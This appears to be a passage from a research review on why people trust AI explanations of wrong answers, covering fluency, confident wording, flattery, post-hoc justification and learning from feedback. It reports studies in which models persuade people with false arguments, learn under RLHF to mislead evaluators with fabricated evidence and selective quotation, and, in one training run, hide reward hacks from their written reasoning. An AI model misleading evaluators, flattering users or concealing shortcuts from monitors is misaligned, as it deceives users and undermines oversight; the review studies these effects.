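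That result fits the fluency account, but the clumsy translation was harder to understand as well as less pleasant to read. Half of the participants who had understood all the other passages got a simple question about its meaning wrong, so they had a good reason to trust it less. The experiment also used only one passage of each kind.

Two more recent experiments don't isolate fluency either. Zhang and colleagues found that 81 people, given no other help, could not tell fluent fabrications from true text. They rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the true texts 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the experiment compared false text with true text rather than fluent text with clumsy text, so it can't show that fluency misled anyone. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how warm a chatbot's answers were and how far it tailored them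 to the user. Both changes also made the answers easier to read, so the effect of readability is hard to separate from the effects of warmth and tailoring.

Persuasive AI text is often harder to read than human text, according to the usual readability formulas. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's messages required about eight years of schooling to understand, while the human persuaders' messages required three and a half. The AI legal advice that readers preferred to lawyers' advice was also harder to read, and so were the AI-written articles in *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025).

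These formulas measure the length of words and sentences, which is not the same as how easy a text feels. A reply such as "Yes, it is" scores as very easy, although it explains nothing. AI text sometimes does better when researchers ask readers directly. Readers found GPT-3's medical answers easier to understand than the doctors'. Readers in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) also found AI text clearer and more engaging than human text, but they considered the two about equally competent and trustworthy.

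### The feeling of having understood

A bad explanation can leave readers feeling that they understand, just as a good one does. People tend to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. In their procedure, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, participants rated their understanding lower than before.

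The illusion of understanding was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Meyers et al. found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023) that explaining even an unrelated phenomenon can expose the illusion.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered the gaps in their knowledge when they had to supply the steps themselves. Someone reading an AI's explanation doesn't have to supply any, and may not notice that a step is missing or wrong. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them. They may assume they understand the mechanism because they can follow what happens.

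The best evidence that this feeling affects trust in AI comes from *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026). Participants saw charts that specialists use to show which factors influenced an AI's decision. Adding a language model's written explanation raised participants' sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. Both rose for all seven types of chart, and rose more among people who had seen fewer such charts before. The researchers' analysis suggests that trust rose because people felt they understood.

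*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI after reading its explanations, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. If people trust an explanation because it makes them feel they understand the AI, whether or not they do, a wrong explanation could win trust as easily as a right one. This is plausible, but it combines results from different studies, none of which compared right explanations with wrong ones.

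### Length and density

In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question, DeepSeek 51 and human persuaders 14. They all sent two or three messages per question, so the models' messages were longer. Claude's sentences were twice as long as people's (10.9 words against 5.4), and a larger share of its words were difficult (26% against 18%). Claude used about 18 difficult words per question and people used about two, mostly because Claude wrote more.

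Longer text could persuade because it has room for more arguments and facts, which may be good reasons to change one's mind if they are true. It could also persuade because readers take length and difficult vocabulary as signs of expertise, as Liu and colleagues suggest, without weighing the arguments. The second possibility is more worrying because a model can write at length about anything.

The available experiments don't separate the effect of length from the effect of factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of the models' replies, the models were no longer more persuasive than coached debaters, but their replies also contained two thirds fewer factual claims. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people who received longer answers were not more persuaded. But tailoring an answer to the user added only 21 words on average, which is small compared with the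 difference in length between Claude's answers and a human persuader's. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with more messages were no more persuasive, but they counted messages, not words.

### Certainty

People tend to think that confident speakers know more, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. To test whether this helped Claude, Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of word in the quiz chats. "Maximizers", such as "completely" and "totally", express the extreme end of a scale. "Boosters", such as "deeply", are strong but less absolute. "Hedges", such as "maybe" and "probably", express doubt.

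They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of Claude's lead could have come from a particular feature of its writing. This method multiplies how much more Claude used the feature than people did by how much compliance rose with the feature when the type of persuader was held constant. If either number is close to zero, the feature explains almost none of the lead. Claude scored 0.15 higher than people on the researchers' measure of maximizers, and each extra point on that measure went with 10.4 percentage points more compliance, so maximizers could account for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead.

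The table shows the results when the researchers analysed five features together. Claude's total lead in this analysis was about 7.9 points.

| Feature of the chat | Claude compared with people | Part of Claude's lead (percentage points) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizers ("completely") | more | 1.4 | yes |
| Total words | more | 4.8 | no |
| Boosters ("deeply") | fewer | 0.3 | no |
| Hedges ("maybe") | fewer | −0.2 | no |
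| Positive or negative tone | about the same | −0.2 | no |

Maximizers were the only feature that explained a significant part of Claude's lead, though they accounted for less than a fifth of it. Claude hedged less than people did, but quiz takers were about as likely to comply with persuaders who hedged a lot as with those who hedged little. Quiz takers complied more with persuaders whose tone was more positive, but Claude's tone was about the same as people's, so tone can't explain its lead.

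Length may still have mattered. The estimate for total words is more than three times the one for maximizers, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 10.9 points, so the effect could be large or absent. Claude wrote about 620 more words than a person over the whole quiz. Probably few human chats were as long as Claude's, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the effects of Claude's other differences. When the researchers analysed length without the other features, the evidence for an effect was borderline.

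Liu and colleagues are cautious about the result for maximizers too. They did not plan the analysis in advance, and they counted words without looking at how the persuaders used them. "You're absolutely right", which flatters the reader, would count the same as "that is absolutely false", which contradicts them. Maximizers may also tend to appear alongside something else persuasive that the researchers did not measure. The researchers also did not assign persuaders to use these words, so some may have written "absolutely" because the quiz taker was already agreeing.

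The DeepSeek result also supports a role for confident wording, since maximizers were again associated with higher compliance, as were boosters. But DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude and was still less persuasive overall, so other features of its messages must have reduced their effect. This comparison is again weaker than the one with Claude because it lacked random assignment.

AI text isn't always more certain than human text. The AI-written COVID-19 articles, for example, scored slightly lower for certainty. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a chain of AI models passed on a text about artificial sweeteners roughly 100 times. Readers who compared the two versions found the final one more credible than the original, whether the original was cautious or assertive, and thought its level of confidence more appropriate. For the cautious text, the rating for appropriate confidence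 rose from 3.72 to 4.74.

AI rewriting can make a text more credible even when the original was already assertive. But readers were no more willing to use artificial sweeteners afterwards, which suggests the rewriting improved their opinion of the text more than it changed what they would do. The models may also have changed the content while rewriting it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style.

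### Mathematics, false details and flattery

Word counts show little about what a persuader argued, so Jones and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 3,563 conversations from their four experiments for 14 features, such as whether the persuader used mathematics, made a false statement or flattered the other person. On a sample that two of the researchers also labelled, the model's labels agreed with theirs about as well as the two researchers' labels agreed with each other.

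In the experiment that compared GPT-5 with human advisers, the model used mathematics in 59% of conversations and the humans did in 13%. The model also appealed more often to general principles, such as scientific laws, and used more analogies. Across the experiments, models used mathematics more often when they argued for a true answer than for a false one, so a calculation was some evidence that the model was right. But they also used it to argue for false answers, and a reader who can't follow a calculation can't tell whether it supports a true answer or a false one.

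When arguing for true answers, GPT-5 made false statements in 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for people. Most of its errors were wrong details within a sound argument, and nearly half came from a question about whether a billiard ball is smoother than an Earth shrunk to the same size. GPT-5 repeatedly said that Mount Everest would stick out by about 0.15 mm, but the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. People were more likely to invent a fact, claiming for example that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity".

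A wrong number is harder to notice than a wrong explanation of how helium works, especially when everything around it is correct. GPT-5 was more accurate than people only when accuracy helped with its task. When it had to defend a false answer, it made false statements in 96% of conversations, slightly more often than people did (88%).

Jones and colleagues compared conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant to see which features were associated with success. Mathematics did not predict success, although it was one of the clearest differences between GPT-5 and people. The analysis compared only models' conversations, so it can't rule out that mathematics gave models an advantage over people.

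Flattery was the most consistent predictor of persuasion. When a model flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that it would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high, equivalent to the difference between a 50% chance and about a 71% chance. Jones and colleagues controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation, including whether they disagreed, because a model may be more complimentary to someone who already seems friendly. But they did not randomly assign models to flatter, so they can't show that flattery caused the persuasion.

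Flattery is also unlikely to explain much of why GPT-5 was more persuasive than the human advisers. GPT-5 flattered participants in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

Misleading statements, which are technically true but point to the wrong conclusion, were also associated with success. This result is less reliable because the human labellers often disagreed about which statements were misleading, and persuaders almost never used them without outright false ones. Appeals to authority were associated with failure, as was acknowledging the participant's view with phrases like "I get why you'd think that, but". Models may have used these phrases mainly with people who were already resisting. Neither association with failure remained significant when the researchers accounted for the other features.

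### What quiz teams chose and what was right

A feature can make an explanation persuasive without causing over-trust if it appears mainly in explanations of right answers. Readers go wrong when they rely on features that are about as common in explanations of wrong answers as in explanations of right ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested how well 57 features of AI explanations each predicted whether the answer was right and whether people chose it.

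The researchers ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. For part of each game, a team first agreed on its own answer to a question. It then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. People outside the research team built the 16 systems on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the explanations varied widely. The 57 features of the explanations included length, readability and words expressing doubt or certainty, as well as eight qualities that GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5.

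The best single sign of a right answer was whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question. Using this alone, the researchers could predict with 76% accuracy whether the AI was right. Using only the coherence of the reasoning, they reached 72%. Always predicting "right" would have scored about 59%, the share of the AI's answers that were right.

The features that predicted people's choices were more superficial. The best predictor was the presence of quotation marks, which predicted the chosen explanation 70% of the time. Similarity in meaning to the question did so 66% of the time, and the share of words that also appeared in the question did so 63% of the time. All three were poor signs that the answer was right. An explanation can quote the question, stay on its subject and repeat its words but still draw the wrong conclusion. Repeated words may also feel familiar and so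 be easy to process, which would connect this finding to fluency, but the study did not measure that.

Citing specific clues from the question as evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both whether an answer was correct and whether people chose it. In one round, one AI gave the same answer as the team with 95% confidence, and the other gave a different answer with 80%. A player trusted the second one's "citation more" because it referred to the text of the question. The team switched to that answer and was right. Across the study, though, this feature predicted correctness much better (74%) than it predicted people's choices (58% at most).

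The two lists differ partly because of how Gor and colleagues measured the features. A computer can detect quotation marks without any information about the subject. When GPT-4o rated whether an explanation showed understanding, it may have been able to answer the question itself and given higher marks to explanations that reached the correct answer. A reader who doesn't know the answer can't easily judge explanations that way.

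The researchers did not add or remove quotation marks, so these also may not have caused anyone to choose an explanation. One researcher watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons that teams gave. When teams revised their answers and had a real choice between candidates, they relied on the two AIs' agreement in about 55% of cases, their own knowledge in about a third, and an explanation in only about 4%.

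These players were also hard to mislead. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. Readers who know less about the subject have less knowledge to check a persuasive text against and might rely more on quotation marks and repeated words, but the study included no such readers.

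## Why does a model write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer?

A model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer even when nobody has told it to mislead, for two main reasons. When the answer comes first, the model tends to generate reasons that support it. And when developers train a model on human approval, they reward answers that look right to the raters, including some wrong ones.

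### Reasons that come after the answer

A model writes by continuing the conversation so far, so an answer already in it influences every word of the explanation that follows. In the text that models learn from, reasons for B usually follow the words "The answer is B because", so a model is likely to continue with reasons for B whether or not B is right. Danry and colleagues relied on this tendency when they had GPT-3 argue both for and against the same headlines.

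Suppose someone asks a model whether a litre of water or a litre of cooking oil weighs more, and the model wrongly answers "oil". Asked why, it writes that oil has larger molecules than water and is thicker, so a litre of it contains more matter. The first two claims are true, but they don't make oil heavier. If the model had answered "water", it would probably have mentioned that oil floats on water, which shows that water is heavier. This invented example illustrates how a model that has learned all these facts can leave out the decisive one because it doesn't fit the answer.

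A model's explanation doesn't always support its first answer, since the model may correct a mistake while writing the explanation. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text before the final answer. This reasoning can influence the answer instead of only justifying it. But a trace can still just justify an answer that the model was already likely to give for some other reason.

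### Explaining a wrong answer on request

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) studies how models explain wrong answers they are given. It uses the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look correct. The researchers took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, picked the second-best option for each, and told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude to convince an audience that it was "definitely correct". Online workers rated how convincing the option was before and after reading the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5.

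GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53. The increases were much smaller for Claude (3.66 to 3.72) and GPT-3.5 (3.74 to 3.84), though all three were statistically significant. These figures are a poor guide to which model was most persuasive, because workers' initial ratings, given before they read any explanation, differed by up to 0.78 points between models, more than GPT-4's explanations added. Workers who rated the same option also often disagreed.

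The content of the explanations is more informative. In a second task, the models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the first sentence described two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water. The second said only that two boys were throwing pebbles into a body of water, so it clearly follows from the first. GPT-4, which had to defend "neutral", argued that the second sentence was accurate but left out details such as the boys' clothes and the path. That is true, but it addresses whether the second sentence is complete, not whether it follows from the first.

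Ajwani and colleagues call this reframing, and found it in over 90% of the explanations for this task. In the explanations for everyday-knowledge questions, 67% to 79% presented evidence selectively, while at most 5% appealed to authority. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to count the strategies. They had asked for a confident tone and for reasons against the other options, so the figures don't show how often models use these strategies without such instructions. They expect models to use the same strategies when explaining right answers, but didn't count them there.

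In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible the answers to common-sense questions were. On average, ratings rose when people read a model's argument for an answer and fell when they read one against it. Ordinary people count as experts on these questions, so a lack of specialist knowledge doesn't explain the effect.

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this paper and *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) as evidence that people often find a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong. They connect both with adversarial helpfulness. But Ajwani and colleagues chose the wrong answers themselves, and Palta and colleagues used arguments for and against given answers. The subtitle of *When AI Persuades* refers to "adversarial explanation attacks", which also suggests deliberate manipulation.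 This research is good evidence that models can make a wrong answer more convincing on request, but weaker evidence about how they explain their own mistakes.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) examines models' own mistakes. It compares each explanation with words that count as evidence for or against the predicted answer in a simple outside model. Explanations of right and wrong predictions differed systematically, so a model's justification of a mistake can contain signs that something is wrong, though readers may not notice them.

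### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a chatbot's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

Developers want correct answers, but raters can reward only what looks correct to them, often after a short reading. If raters approve a wrong answer with a convincing argument as readily as a right answer, training doesn't favour the right one. A model can then get higher ratings by producing more convincing arguments without producing better answers, and on hard questions this may be easier than finding the right answer.

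Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to make wrong answers convincing during ordinary training, without being told to deceive. They used two small models, Llama 2 for questions about long texts and DeepSeek-Coder for programming problems. People evaluated answers from each model's pre-RLHF and post-RLHF versions without knowing which version had produced them.

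For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers saw a passage of several thousand words, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

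The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
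|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the models' answers more often after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The last column includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in approval there can't come from a change in which questions it failed.

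In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two answers. The time limit probably contributed, because few people can read several thousand words in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. They might have caught more errors with more time, but many people who rate or use chatbots don't spend long on an answer either.

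Wen and colleagues tested whether the problem came from RLHF itself or only from the imperfect reward. When they rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause, and that the problem is smaller where developers can check answers automatically and train on the result.

The programming result is less direct evidence about human approval, because there weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model. The researchers instead rewarded programs for passing each problem's two simplest tests, since people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. This reward correlated with human evaluations (0.59) almost as well as two people's evaluations correlated with each other (0.63). But it encouraged programs that pass simple tests, so it's less surprising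 that people who wrote simple tests missed the errors.

### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. One started by defending option A and ended by defending option B. The model also invented evidence, some of it nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, its logical errors were subtler, and its invented evidence was more persuasive. In one argument about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

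The model also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. These could mislead even evaluators who looked them up, because the quotations were accurate but misleadingly selected.

After RLHF, the model's wrong programs were harder to read because they had more complicated structures and were less often divided into small, named parts that a reader could check one at a time. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the official tests and the one written before it passed 58.3%. The worse program passed all of the evaluator's own tests, but the better one did not. In such cases, the evaluator usually found an error in the program written before RLHF at the first attempt. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

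The study also gives a reason to distinguish deliberate from accidental misleading. An earlier method used a model's internal activity to detect, almost perfectly, when a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs was writing them. A similar method did little better than guessing on the programming model after RLHF.

Both models in the study had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and were weak even by 2024 standards. The effect may be much larger or smaller in current models. But later evidence from Google shows a related problem in reasoning traces when training changes how a model's text looks.

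### Does the explanation mention what influenced the answer?

Researchers can't directly observe whether an explanation is faithful, so they test it indirectly. One common method is to plant a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards another option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Select the cases in which the model switches to C.
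4. Check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

If the model switches to C but gives only reasons about the subject, the explanation has probably left out what changed the answer. The hint can also be a superficial pattern, such as the order of the options. Turpin and colleagues planted such patterns and found that they could bias a model's written reasoning towards wrong answers. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) concludes that written reasoning does not always cause the answer that follows it. The paper also examines statements such as "I'm uncertain", which seem to describe a model's internal state. Rewording a situation could change these statements while the model's functional state stayed the same.

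A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so researchers using a hint test need to repeat the question without the hint to see how often the model switches to C anyway. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a change as trivial as removing a comma can change a model's answer. A hint might therefore change the answer partly because it alters the prompt, regardless of the hint's content.

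Another method is to remove the words an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. If an explanation cites the word "wonderful" as the reason a model rated a review as positive, removing that word should make a positive rating less likely. But models may still give a rating after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. The explanation may have been unfaithful, or the model may have relied on something else once the cited words were missing.

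A third kind of test measures whether explanations help predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that they do. Such results don't necessarily contradict failed hint tests, since an explanation can give useful information about a model and still omit an important influence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The tests' conclusions vary across tasks and models, and nobody has settled how to validate them.

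### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less faithful. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

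Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run. Over the same run, features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

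The 61% refers to vocabulary, and the number of shortcuts that the model openly mentioned probably fell much less. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 in its reasoning and about 80 of the later 126, so the number it left out would have risen from about 11 to 46.

In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The result is limited because the run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

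In Google's run, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the training signal depended on how the text looked, and the text came to look better without a matching improvement in what the model did. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF because the arguments were more convincing, whereas in Google's run the reasoning became a less accurate record of how the model had reached its solutions. That matters most to people who monitor models for misbehaviour.

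### Explanations as arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that a model's explanations of its own answers often sound plausible but may not describe how the model reached those answers. They argue that these explanations can still be useful, and propose that people evaluate them as arguments instead. An explanation can bring up assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives that help someone form their own judgement.

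This proposal works well when a reader can check the argument. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was unfaithful, but anyone can follow the steps and confirm the answer. The proposal also suits faithful explanations of wrong answers. When a model cites Sydney's size as the reason it is Australia's capital, the reader still has to judge whether size is a good reason.

A faithful explanation can still help the reader in that case. The city's size is a weak reason, so stating it makes the mistake easier to see. A justification that the model generates after answering might instead mention Sydney's government buildings or its role in the country's history, which would hide the weakness.

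Faithfulness is also essential when the question is about the model rather than the answer. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but cites a low income. The income might be a legitimate reason to refuse the loan, so a reader could agree with the argument without learning that the model had used the postcode. Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to support audits of this kind, and write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim is hard to reconcile with treating explanations simply as arguments, unless the reader can confirm the argument independently.

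In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators treated the model's text as an argument and had the passage in front of them, but they still approved most of the wrong answers the model gave after RLHF. Thinking of an explanation as an argument may therefore not help a reader who sees one skilful argument and has little time to look for what it omits.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest a different format for important decisions, in which the model presents arguments and a person decides. A doctor, for example, would see the clinical evidence for and against several possible diagnoses. Their opinion paper doesn't test the idea, but the format addresses a problem with explanations that follow an answer, which tend to leave out evidence against it. If the person who asked about oil and water had also received an argument for water, it would probably have mentioned that oil floats.

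## Do people learn when to stop believing the AI?

People can learn to distrust a model that keeps misleading them, but in the most direct experiments they did so only when they saw the correct answers. When they didn't see them, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded about as many people as one that had been right four times. The quiz takers who talked to Claude did seem to grow more sceptical without seeing the correct answers, perhaps because they could spot some of its errors themselves.

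### Four conversations, then a test

The first three experiments by Jones and colleagues used much the same procedure as their comparison of GPT-5 with people, but the participants were students and the adviser was GPT-4.5. Each student answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them.

The first four conversations gave the model a different track record in each group. It argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. The researchers chose questions the student had answered confidently, half correctly and half incorrectly. In every group, the model agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students could not judge its accuracy by how often it disagreed with them. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer.

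The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. The fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about, and confidence averaged just over 20 on a scale from 0 (a guess) to 100 (certain).

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, correct answers shown | Persuaded in the fifth, correct answers not shown |
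|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With correct answers shown, the always-right model persuaded significantly more students than the always-wrong one. Without them, the model's record made no detectable difference.

Even the 61% is high compared with the roughly 40% of students who the researchers estimate would have switched by chance, since they were close to guessing. Students who had seen the model fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them still took its answer. They also couldn't tell why it had failed, and considered honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely.

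The first two experiments took place at different times, so differences between the students could have affected the comparison. The third experiment avoided this problem by randomizing which of its 420 students saw correct answers. It was also a harder test, because the fifth question, where the model argued for the wrong answer, was now the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 on average). About half of the students saw only a one-line hint naming the model's answer, with no conversation.

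| Format | Correct answers shown | Persuaded by a model that had always been right | Persuaded by a model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | no | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | no | 19% | 16% |

Again, the model's track record mattered only when students saw the correct answers. When they didn't, the always-wrong model was ahead by 10 points in conversation, but with about 50 students in each group, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

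Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of students and hints 17%. But a good record also made the adviser's hints more persuasive, and on the main measure the researchers found no evidence that it helped conversations more. Students may therefore have learned that the adviser was usually right without coming to trust it personally through conversation. A secondary measure, the change in students' confidence, did suggest that a good record helped more in conversation, but the result only just reached statistical significance.

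*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) similarly reports no learning in an experiment that gave participants AI recommendations but no feedback. Their use of the advice seemed to depend on how confident they already were and whether the AI agreed with them.

### Does trust start high?

Jones and colleagues found that students who had never seen the model give a correct answer relied on it almost as much as those who had seen it be right four times. They had expected students to be wary at first and to rely on the model more as they saw it answer correctly. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. The researchers conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained.

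The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The researchers acknowledge that comparing 83% with 90% was unfair, because GPT-5 was defending a true answer, which is easier, in about 80% of the first conversations but only half of the last ones. They therefore made a second comparison, not planned in advance, using only first conversations in which the answer was equally likely to be true or false. GPT-5 persuaded 74% of people in those.

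From that starting point, a perfect record raised persuasion by 16 points, to 90%, and a record of two right and two wrong lowered it by 19 points, to 55%. So people seem to have gained trust as well as lost it. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found a similar pattern in an experiment with a different kind of AI. Trust rose as people saw the system make accurate predictions and fell after they followed advice that turned out badly.

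Human advisers persuaded 51% of people after being right four times and 45% after being right twice, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 gained significantly more from a perfect record. Participants were about equally good at noticing how often each kind of adviser had been wrong, but when the advisers had always been right, they rated GPT-5 as more reliable than the humans (5.4 against 4.3 out of 7).

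One possible reason is that people expect a machine to behave consistently, so its past successes seem a better guide to its next answer. Another is that the human advisers often gave poor reasons even for true answers, so people may have decided the advisers were right by luck. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

People can also lose too much trust in an AI. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI's answers were right. The questions were about invented facts, so participants had only the AI's stated confidence to go on. They saw the outcome after every bet. For most of the 60 questions, higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be right. But after the first ten questions, one group saw five confident wrong answers in a row.

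The group that saw the AI make confident errors bet about 5 cents per question on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that did not. Its members were also worse at judging when the AI was right (78% against 89%), and after the errors they earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. The AI's confidence was a useful guide again for the last 45 questions, but trust recovered very slowly. A single confident error had no significant effect on bets. People who can see outcomes may therefore need several errors before they become cautious, and may then stay cautious after the AI's confidence is reliable again.

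### What people already know

Without feedback, the main protection against a false argument is knowing something about the subject. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from the four experiments in which a model disagreed with the participant and its record could not explain the result. They estimated how the truth advantage, the extra persuasiveness of true answers, varied with the participant's initial confidence.

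| Initial confidence | Model argues for the right answer | Model argues for the wrong answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 out of 100 | 83% persuaded | 82% persuaded | 1 point |
| 90 out of 100 | 77% persuaded | 60% persuaded | 17 points |

The model could change moderately confident people's answers from right to wrong as easily as from wrong to right. Greater confidence made people much harder to persuade if they were right, but only slightly harder if they were wrong. Confident people who are right may more often have a reason that holds up against a counterargument, such as having seen a helium balloon lean forwards in a car.

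However, people's confidence in their own answers is a poor guide on its own. On these counterintuitive questions, 45% of the answers people gave with a confidence of at least 90 were wrong. Only about a fifth of all answers were that confident, and people are probably even less sure about the questions they bring to a chatbot, since they often ask because they don't know the answer.

Discussion seems to help people use what they know. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, among students who weren't shown the correct answers, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints were no more persuasive when right (25%) than when wrong (32%). A model defending a false answer may say something the reader knows is wrong, while a hint gives the reader nothing to examine.

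But students who resisted the model's false arguments were no more sceptical of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. In the second experiment, students did report that the always-right model had made fewer errors than the others, but noticing this didn't change what they did.

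This gap makes people's own accounts of learning hard to interpret. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, describes users gradually adjusting their trust as they experience a model's mistakes. They may well do so, but a person can also come to see a model as unreliable and still follow its advice.

Two features of the experiments limit what they show about truth. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up its position, almost always when it was defending a false answer. Without those conversations, the overall advantage of true answers fell just short of statistical significance, though the link with confidence became stronger. The true answers were also generally the ones the model would have given if asked normally, so it may have argued better for them. If so, the advantage would shrink or disappear on questions that models normally get wrong.

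### Who is harder to persuade?

The students in the first three experiments also filled in a questionnaire on how easily they were persuaded. Of the traits it measured, need for cognition (how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking) best predicted the results. A student who scored one standard deviation higher was about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. The link with persuasion narrowly missed significance once the researchers corrected for the number of traits they had tested, but the link with changes in confidence remained significant. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues that also found more over-reliance among people with a lower need for cognition.

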